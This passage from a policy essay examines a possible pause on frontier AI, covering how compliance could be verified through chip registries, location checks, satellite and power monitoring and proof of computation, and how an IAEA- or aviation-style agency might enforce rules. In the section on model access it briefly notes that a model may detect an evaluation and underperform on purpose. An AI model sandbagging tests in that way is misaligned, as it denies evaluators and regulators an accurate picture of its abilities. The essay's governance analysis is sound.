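Governments might use the power too readily. ITPro quotes Barlet's warning that a switch without clear standards could cause economic harm. A government might also cut off a foreign rival and cite safety as the reason. The law should therefore specify the conditions for issuing an order, have each order expire after a short period unless a court renews it, and require the government to publish its reasons. These limits would not remove the risk of abuse, but governments can already issue broad orders under laws written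 for other purposes, as the order to Anthropic shows.

### Rivals, stored-up hardware and lost time

Most critics of a pause expect rivals to carry on. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thinks each company should hold back its own products until they are safe. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would lose business if everyone slowed down. Huang's rule also applies only to releasing products, but the Hugging Face agents caused trouble before they were released.

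The worry about rivals is still serious. Two countries might both prefer slowing down together to racing, while each fears being the only one to slow down. Unless each can check that the other has slowed down, both will probably keep going. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) makes this case against a slowdown by one side. The objection is weaker against short pauses, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work without waiting for China.

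China has responded coolly to Amodei's plan. Its foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He thinks Beijing regards AI as essential to its sovereignty and does not want to endanger its progress after years of catching up.

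The terms of the plan explain much of this reaction. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead over autocracies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing has little reason to accept a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but it shares some of the concern. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, told The Guardian that there was more common ground than people might assume, and the September edition of China's safety framework covers self-improving AI. Beijing might therefore respond differently to an offer that set equal limits for both countries.

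Another objection is that if a treaty stopped large training runs but factories continued to make chips, developers would restart with far more compute. If the compute available for one run doubled each year, runs after a two-year halt would be four times as large, and researchers might face a sudden jump in AI ability instead of a series of smaller steps. This is a good argument against a ban that expires on a fixed date. Governments could reduce the problem by raising the limit on training runs gradually or by also controlling the supply of chips.

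The value of a pause also depends on what researchers can learn during it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. If he is right, a useful pause would stop developers from building stronger models but let safety researchers keep working with existing ones.

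Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, thinks it is too late for a halt. Mottley has said that "the horse has already bolted" (dpa-AFX, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), though she concludes that governments should regulate. They are right about models that anyone can already download. It is less clear that it is too late to prevent new models, because training one at the frontier still takes a great many chips, and the United States and China control most of the leading compute.

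That makes a worldwide halt physically possible but still politically unlikely. American voters may be more open to it than their president. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to josefely. The question did not mention a treaty, higher prices or Chinese competition, so the result is weak evidence of what people would accept in exchange for slower progress. Even a president who wanted an equal pause with China could not safely agree to one without a way to check what Chinese data centres were running, and Beijing would need to be able to check American ones.

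## Verifying that states and companies comply

Verification means checking whether a state or company is following a rule, rather than taking its word for it. Without verification, rival governments are unlikely to agree to a pause or any other serious limit. Much of the work on verification for AI starts from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which explains how inspectors could enforce rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips.

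### What an inspector would have to find out

An agreement on frontier AI would raise up to four factual questions:

- How much compute did a developer use?
- What did the developer use it for?
- How capable is the resulting model?
- If the developer promised to halt, has it halted?

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because chips are physical objects that need buildings and electricity. Checking what they are used for is harder, since the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

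*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared uses of compute from undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors need to confirm that the developer's account is true and that the model meets the rules. For undeclared uses, they need to establish that known data centres are running nothing undeclared and that no hidden data centres exist. The working paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and it warns that complying with a technical rule does not prove that a model is safe.

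The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it can establish | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What the developer claims | Yes, but they need checking |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that an insider knows about | Yes |
| Satellite images and power records | Whether a large site exists | Yes, above about 10 megawatts (MW) |
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold which chips | Not at international level |
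| Location checks in chips | Roughly where a chip is running | Prototypes and early products |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are at a site | Yes, with the host's consent |
| Proof of computation | What the chips were used for | Prototypes only |
| Access to the model | What the model can do | Yes, but tests can miss abilities |

### Company reports and whistleblowers

Governments could immediately require developers to report their chips, large training runs and test results. A developer can leave out a run or understate its size, so these reports do not verify compliance on their own, but they give inspectors specific claims to test. If a company declares 20,000 chips at a site and the electricity bill suggests 60,000, inspectors can ask the company to explain the difference.

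As a cheap cross-check, an auditor can follow a sample of chips through invoices, customs filings and warehouse records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies.

Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected, confidential way to report a breach. They need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. A large secret training run would involve many engineers, any of whom might report it. However, whistleblowing is less likely when few people know about a breach or when those who know are loyal, and a government that punishes informants can keep a small team quiet. Interviews with staff have a similar weakness because people can lie. Intelligence agencies can also look for breaches without the other state's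 permission, but they may be unable to publish their evidence, so third countries would have to trust the agencies' claims.

### Satellite images and power records

Satellites can photograph a data centre without anyone's consent. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat. Such a site needs an unusually large array of cooling towers for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

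In a test, one image classifier showed the same pattern. It identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of these. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A state could also disguise a site, and they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

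Electricity records can help inspectors identify data centres, which, unlike offices, draw nearly constant power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and cold stores show the same pattern, so inspectors would still have to visit or make enquiries. They would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

### A registry of chips

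A chip registry would record each advanced AI chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. It is feasible because few companies make the essential parts and machines. The main ones are TSMC, the three producers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the smallest circuits. As long as there are so few suppliers, inspectors could count new chips at a handful of factories.

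Chips already sold would be difficult to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Many of the others probably have ordinary owners too, but the paper estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for. An international registry would therefore begin with a large gap unless states declared their existing stock.

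Inspectors could test a chip registry by asking owners to produce some of the chips listed in it. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, American officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from another country. An international agreement would need a neutral office to receive the chips.

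Checking a small random sample of chips is likely to reveal a large diversion. If a company has secretly moved 5% of its chips and officials ask for 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%. The calculation assumes that the company cannot pass off a substitute with the right serial number, so staff at the receiving office would have to examine each chip properly.

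### Location checks built into chips

A location check estimates how far a chip is from a computer in a known place, called a landmark server.

1. The server sends the chip a short message that the chip could not have predicted.
2. The chip answers with a secret key stored inside it, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures how long the answer took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server queries a chip and receives the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way. An answer that reaches a server in Singapore this quickly therefore cannot have come from a chip in mainland China.

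Anyone hiding a chip could delay its answers, which makes the result uninformative, so inspectors should treat repeated slow answers as a reason to visit. Making a distant chip look closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could do it by taking over a landmark server or by using private high-speed fibre, which can produce a false result in a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds. The check also cannot track a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. Developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is cheap by the industry's standards.

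In July 2025, the Trump administration recommended exploring location verification features for AI chips, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, whether through signals, inspections or company statements. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could verify chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, a member of the association, did not confirm this, and Foster had nothing in writing.

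The industry's objection looked much weaker by early December, when Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In the same week, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, though it had not yet become law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

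Officials can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it. The bill also gives officials no way to switch off a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), though Foster plans a stricter proposal that would require each advanced chip to check for a valid licence before going online.

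That proposal may make an international system harder to negotiate. China already distrusts Western verification tools, and it rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking and remotely disabling chips, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). If the same feature can locate a chip and shut it down, Beijing has good reason to see it as a foreign off switch. An agreement would be more acceptable if the chips only reported their location, both countries could examine the software, and Chinese chips had to carry it too.

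### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a registry and examine the network that links them. On-site inspection is well tested for many kinds of goods, and it gives better evidence of a building's contents than aerial or satellite images. However, it is expensive, and inspectors may see a lot that is unrelated to the rule they are checking.

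In a 2026 criminal case, American prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers to hide the missing equipment from inspectors, and one allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of everyone they meet and make sure the machines run.

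Video inspections cost less, but someone could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. To make this harder, an inspector can ask staff to do something unplanned, such as opening a particular server rack or holding up a code.

Even a perfect inspection shows only what is there that day. To learn whether the chips were used to train a forbidden model last month, inspectors need records that the operator could not have altered.

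### Proving what a chip computed

Shavit proposed a way to create such records. During training, the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights or a fingerprint of them, a short code calculated from the weights. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the training data and settings. An inspector would later pick some of the snapshots and repeat short stretches of the training. If the declared data and settings led from one snapshot to the next, the repeated calculation should give a matching result. Since the inspector repeats only small samples, the check needs far less compute than the original run.

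The scheme has known gaps. Older chips may lack the necessary software, small runs may produce no snapshot, and a developer could copy in weights it trained elsewhere. It also works only on chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit combined it with tracking of the chip supply.

There are now two main ways to produce the evidence. One uses security features inside the chip. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the machine's operator and can certify which program is running. The other uses separate recording devices on the network cables. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, favours separate devices over new on-chip features. According to the report, engineers might design and install such devices after several months of focused work, whereas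 new features would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Rival states could also examine a simple recorder more easily than an advanced processor.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the idea of devices that record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A complete record would limit what an operator could later claim about the work done inside. Someone would still have to analyse the record, and the design would not help find undeclared chips.

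Two companies have prototype verification tools, according to Free Times. Lucid Computing is building software that runs in the protected part of a chip and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the chip is running a particular model or doing training. Amodo Design's tool repeats parts of the computation and compares the results. Neither tool can find a hidden data centre, and both need the operator's cooperation.

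Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, though they expect that people could get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially. Both forecasts depend on governments funding the work, and five years is a long time in a field where leading systems' abilities can change within months.

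### Checking that a halt is real

A complete shutdown is the easiest halt to verify. If every chip at a site is off, its power use falls to almost nothing, and a few instruments can confirm that it stays that low.

Most governments would want to stop training while letting hospitals and businesses keep using existing models. This is much harder to check because the chips stay on, and a developer could secretly use some of them for training. Reinforcement learning also runs the model in the same way as normal service, to generate many attempts at a task, and the developer then trains the model on the results.

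*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests several ways to make AI training impractical. Operators could prove that known, permitted work accounts for more than 95% of the computing. They could erase the chips' memory every few minutes, before a newly trained model could be copied out. Inspectors could also recompute the outputs to check that nobody was smuggling out training data. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms to get around any one of these measures, unless AI sped up the research. No one has yet properly tested any of them against a determined government.

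At a site with 146,000 H100 chips, the 5% not covered by the 95% figure is about 7,300 chips. In 100 days they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a substantial training run. Very large data centres would therefore need stricter accounting than small ones.

### Access to the model

To measure what a model can do, evaluators need to use it, preferably without the safety filters that would make it refuse dangerous requests. They might ask it to break into a test network or plan a laboratory procedure, then compare the result with a capability threshold.

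National institutes and other outside evaluators already test models with developers' consent. These tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the model may detect the test and underperform, or different instructions may bring out the ability later. Evaluators also need to know that the company will release the model they tested. A fingerprint of the tested model's weights can show whether the deployed model is identical, provided that someone can check the deployed copy.

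Washington and Beijing may make some progress on verification. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the two governments would discuss how to share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Sharing a method is much less sensitive than letting the other country run it on an unreleased model, so it is a reasonable first step. But neither government could tell from a shared method whether the other had reported its results honestly.

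### Two training runs, one visible and one not

An H100 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format often used for training. In practice, a large run might achieve 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would then do:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs. The table compares two runs at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling.

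| | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 100 days | About 146,000 | About 2,900 |
| Power | About 205 MW | About 4 MW |
| Share of a million unaccounted-for chips | About 15% | About 0.3% |
| Visible from a satellite at one site | Yes, unless very well hidden | Probably not |

The larger run needs as much power as a small power station produces. It would also need a new substation, a vast cooling system and a sizeable staff. A government might hide one of these, but hiding all of them would be hard.

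The smaller run could take place in an ordinary-looking industrial building. A developer willing to take a year could do the same computation with about 800 chips drawing little more than 1 MW.

On these assumptions, a 10 MW site can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Proposed limits fall both above and below this figure. *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 410 MW for 100 days. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take only about 290 chips and 0.4 MW over the same period. Satellites could therefore help to enforce the first limit, but enforcing MIRI's limit would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.

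Better algorithms make the problem worse over time. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a fiftieth of the compute, the larger run would shrink to the size of the smaller one. If the power requirement halved every year, it would fall from 205 MW to below 10 MW in less than five years. More efficient chips would shorten that period by using less electricity for the same calculation. A treaty with a fixed compute limit would gradually stop covering the abilities it was meant to address, and repeatedly lowering the limit would make the treaty harder to enforce.

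Developers can also divide a run between sites. To keep each site below 10 MW, the larger run would need at least 21 networked sites. Coordinating them normally wastes some time and compute, and each extra site gives inspectors another chance to detect the run. Harack and colleagues nevertheless make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one. If that happens, inspectors cannot safely ignore small data centres.

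Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits fall. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain more reliable, since inspectors can follow each chip. States would therefore do well to start a chip registry soon, before more untracked chips accumulate, even if they have not agreed on what to limit.

### What each approach takes on trust

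UN texts usually mention verification without naming a method. Neither the Call for Control nor Singapore's foreign minister says whether a new institution's inspectors would count chips, read computer logs or test models. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a UN scientific advisory board's brief does define verification, as independent confirmation of how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety tests were done properly.

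The UN approach currently assumes that the necessary verification tools will exist and that the major powers will allow their use. A short political appeal need not contain engineering details, but if the tools will take about five years to develop, someone has to start funding them well before a treaty is ready.

American export controls are more concrete, since officials can examine licences, buyers and shipments. Officials mostly take on trust what happens after the goods arrive, although location checks would reduce this problem. The controls let Washington inspect chips it has allowed another country to buy, but they give no other country the right to inspect American data centres. They also do not cover chips that China makes itself. Officials can therefore use export controls to test useful techniques, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but the controls alone cannot reassure both sides.

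Voluntary commitments rely most heavily on the company's own account. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). An auditor with good access could learn more about a model than a foreign inspector would be allowed to see. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and it is most likely to do so when the auditor's findings would be expensive.

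### Inspection and the protection of secrets

Much of the information that would reassure an inspector would also be valuable to a competitor or a foreign army. Model weights can be copied and used immediately, and training data and methods may represent years of research. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, even a record of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how quickly a country can assemble compute in a crisis and which sites support its military. A rival could also store data that looks harmless now and learn more from it later as analysis improves.

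War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to check exactly what information inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, inspectors might receive only a certificate that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, without the data or code behind it. No one has yet shown that this can work against a hostile state.

The most ambitious technical proposal, described by Harack and colleagues, is a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A developer would first publish fingerprints of its models and data, then later bring the encrypted originals to the centre, where computers would check that they matched. The other state could then run secret tests on them. Both sides would see the results, without the tester getting the model or the developer learning the test questions. Every part of the system would need to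 resist some of the world's best hackers, and a single successful theft would probably end the arrangement.

Some proposed checks would intrude on ordinary users too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatically screening everything people type into AI models and everything the models produce for signs of forbidden research. That would expose confidential business and private conversations to a monitoring system, even if no human read them. Checks limited to training compute could avoid this and should come first.

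Military computing is the hardest to verify, and UN resolutions and China's new organisation leave it out. If inspectors could not enter military data centres, a government could move a forbidden training run there. Keeping civilian and military chips in separate buildings would make civilian inspections easier for states to accept, but they would still need some control over the military sites, such as limits on how many chips they receive.

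No verification method will remove all doubt, so governments will have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without on-site inspections. AI negotiators might reach a similar bargain, limiting the enormous training runs that satellites and chip records can reveal and leaving smaller ones for later. Such a treaty would be worth having while the most dangerous models still need runs of that size, and the parties would have to use that time to develop better checks.

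## Powers and enforcement of an international AI agency

An inspector can report that a country has broken a rule, but someone else has to decide whether the report is right and what should follow. Politicians who want an international AI agency usually compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Singapore's foreign minister has made this comparison, and A News reported that Støre compared the institution in the Call for Control to the IAEA. The IAEA's procedure has five steps, and some would transfer to AI much better than others.

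### The IAEA's safeguards, step by step

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA "safeguards", which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

IAEA inspections begin with a declaration in which the state lists its nuclear material and where it is held. Plant operators, some of them private electricity companies, keep the records and pass them to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. For AI, a state would declare its large data centres, the advanced chips in each and any training run above an agreed size. It would need a law obliging companies to report all this, because they hold the model weights, the training records and most of the test results. Cloud computing can divide the reporting between two states. If a French company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, Malaysia could declare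 the chips and France the training run, and inspectors could compare the two declarations.

The next step is accounting, which rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. A site that starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships out 3,000 and scraps 1,000 should have 58,000. If inspectors count 57,200, then 800 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted one by one and carry serial numbers, while some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters.

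A tally that checks for missing material can't detect the copying of model weights, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters. For plutonium it uses 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. An AI agency would need a similar figure for chips. Under a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure would be about 2,900 H100s, which could reach the limit in 100 days. Inspectors would have to notice the loss within about three months to catch the run before it finished. The IAEA's plutonium figure has stayed the same for decades, but better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips that mattered, so an AI agency would have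 to revise its figure regularly, and states would probably argue over every revision.

Inspection is the third step. IAEA inspectors visit declared sites, count and measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites without discovering its secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice in states that accept it. An AI agency should have this power from the start. Seals and cameras in a data centre could show that nobody had removed a chip, but finding out what the chip had computed would require the technical methods described in the previous section.

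The IAEA's Board of Governors, not its inspectors, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board has 35 member states and decides by simple majority, with no vetoes. In 2011 it found, by 17 votes to 6, that Syria had failed to declare a reactor, with Russia and China voting against. An AI board could follow the same rule, although states would disagree over who gets seats. The IAEA's statute favours the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so an equivalent rule for AI would in effect give the United States and China permanent seats.

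An AI board would also often have weaker evidence than a nuclear one. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on tests that the developer may dispute. The board would do well to start with breaches that are easier to prove, such as an undeclared data centre or a refused inspection.

The last step is referral to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot impose sanctions on anyone's trade. The Council's record is mixed:

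- Iran: the Board reported it in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.
- North Korea: the Board referred it in 1993, and nuclear sanctions came only after its first nuclear test, in 2006.
- Syria: the Council took no action after the 2011 referral.

Even the ten months in Iran's case would be slow for AI, since a developer could finish a large training run and release the model in that time.

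### The countries an AI agency would have to inspect

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept full safeguards. They choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. They therefore have the fewest duties under the system, even though their permanent seats on the Security Council give them the most power to enforce it.

Unlike the nuclear system, an AI agency would need to inspect the most powerful countries, because it would find little worth inspecting outside the United States and China. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the developing countries wary of talk about AI safety feared something like another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Their fear was reasonable, because an agency that inspected Kenya but exempted the United States would repeat the inequality of the nuclear system without dealing with the main source of danger.

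The IAEA also offers its members benefits in return for inspections, such as help with nuclear power, cancer treatment and agriculture. An AI agency could offer poorer countries computing power and training, perhaps through Guterres's proposed fund. That would not attract the United States or China, which would want assurance about each other's AI. A closer precedent for them is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. The United States and China might have to agree on inspections between themselves before an agency could take them over.

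### Aviation, telecommunications and climate

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments supervise their airlines. It publishes the serious failings it finds, and other countries can act on them, but ICAO cannot ground an aircraft itself.

In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious problems with Thailand's aviation regulator, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO issued a public warning about Thailand that June, and in December the American authorities barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

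These penalties worked because Thai airlines wanted to land in Tokyo and Japan could refuse them. Border control is weaker for AI because customers can reach a model over the internet without anyone's permission. But developers still want paying customers and a steady supply of chips, which gives other countries some influence.

Auditing governments would also protect company secrets better than IAEA-style inspections. Auditors could check whether the British regulator had competent staff and adequate legal powers without seeing any model's weights. But they would have to trust the regulator to be strict with its own country's companies.

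The framework Guterres wants is closer to ICAO than to the IAEA. It would leave the rules to each country, but Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that outsiders should be able to verify the safeguards. The proposal still lacks a consequence for countries that fail, which is what made Thailand act.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) would be a model for writing technical standards. Companies can join its work alongside governments, which would suit AI, where companies have most of the expertise. Most ITU standards are voluntary, but its rules on radio frequencies are binding. Countries have an incentive to follow those rules because interference would disrupt their own broadcasts as well as their neighbours'. Developers have no such incentive to follow a standard for testing AI, since skipping the test saves them time and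 money.

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, only assesses evidence, and for AI the UN scientific panel already has that job.

| Body | Main power | After a breach | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites | Board finding, referral to the Security Council | Inspecting data centres and training records |
| ICAO | Audits governments | Public warning, other states restrict flights | Auditing national AI regulators |
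| ITU | Sets standards, coordinates radio frequencies | Mostly negotiation between states | Common testing methods |
| IPCC | Assesses research | Nothing | The UN scientific panel |

### Jurisdictional certification

Robert Trager and colleagues worked out a version of the aviation model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They call it jurisdictional certification because an International AI Organization would certify states, not companies or individual models. It would work like this:

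1. States agree on minimum standards for supervising civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks each state's laws and regulators against those standards.
3. States that meet them receive a certificate.
4. Certified states refuse imports from uncertified states if AI went into making the goods. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

Trager and colleagues suggest that states could be required to adopt both trade bans to earn a certificate. Otherwise, a country could benefit from certification while still selling chips to everyone.

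The design also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It cannot fine these countries, but banks elsewhere check transactions with them more carefully, which makes business slower and more expensive. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists.

For AI, certification would be most useful against regulatory havens. If a developer moved to a small country to avoid safety tests and that country lost its certificate, the developer could no longer buy chips from certified states or sell to their customers. The country would then have a good reason to start testing. Macron's proposed condition on market access would put similar pressure directly on companies.

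The import ban is the weakest part. A car looks the same whether or not an AI model helped design it, and almost every manufactured product may soon involve AI somewhere in its supply chain. A ban on all such goods would be close to a general trade embargo, which few governments would risk. It could also lead to disputes at the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict discrimination between members, although exceptions for health or security might apply. Banning only AI services and the sale of chips would be much easier to administer.

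Certification could keep smaller countries from undercutting the rules, but it could not make the United States or China accept them. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to refuse American AI services that their hospitals and banks may depend on. They would also lose the cooperation of the country that designs most of the leading chips. A chip ban would hurt China less than most countries because China makes some of its own chips.

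### When cheating pays

Any of these agencies would have to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if someone catches it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating gives it an average return of:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating has a positive return unless p exceeds G/(G + L). The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured G or L for frontier AI.

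| Loss if detected | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| L equal to G | More than 0.5 |
| L one fifth of G | More than about 0.83 |

If the penalty is weak, inspectors therefore need a much higher chance of catching the cheater. If each inspection has an independent 30% chance of doing so, two inspections are enough in the first case, with a combined chance of 51%. The second case needs six, because five fall just short.

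Doubt about whether a penalty will follow also raises the required chance of detection. If the loss would equal the gain, G, but the Security Council imposes it only one time in five, the expected loss is one fifth of G, and the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 83%.

A state's gain from cheating is also harder to take away with AI than with nuclear material. A state caught diverting plutonium may have to give it up, but a state caught after a secret training run can keep a hidden copy of the weights. A penalty smaller than the model's value would therefore leave the state better off for cheating even if detection were certain, and L would equal G only if the penalty were twice that value. This makes it far more useful for inspectors to discover a run halfway through than to prove it a year later.

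The formula assumes that governments weigh gains and losses calmly. A government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others may put G at twenty times L, and would then cheat unless the chance of detection exceeded about 95%. No inspectorate could promise to detect small training runs that reliably. Rules that apply equally to rivals would lower G by making each side less afraid of falling behind.

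### The Security Council veto

An agency that relied on the Security Council to impose penalties would have trouble penalizing the United States and China, the states that matter most, because both have a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on sanctions. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect another state. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea, although the sanctions stayed in force.

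The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

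An AI treaty could copy this procedure, under which penalties are agreed in advance and take effect unless a vote stops them. The permanent members of the Security Council accepted it for Iran, but accepting it for themselves would be a much greater concession. Trade penalties that treaty members apply on their own authority, as in jurisdictional certification, are more realistic because they don't need a Council decision.

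### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have to agree on an agency's powers before it can enforce anything. Many UN negotiations work by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, show that the consensus rule can block even a proposal with wide support.

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly inhumane weapons, agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under a 2023 mandate, a formal expert group was to draw up the elements of an instrument "by consensus" (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations that the group had adopted its final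 report on 4 September 2026.

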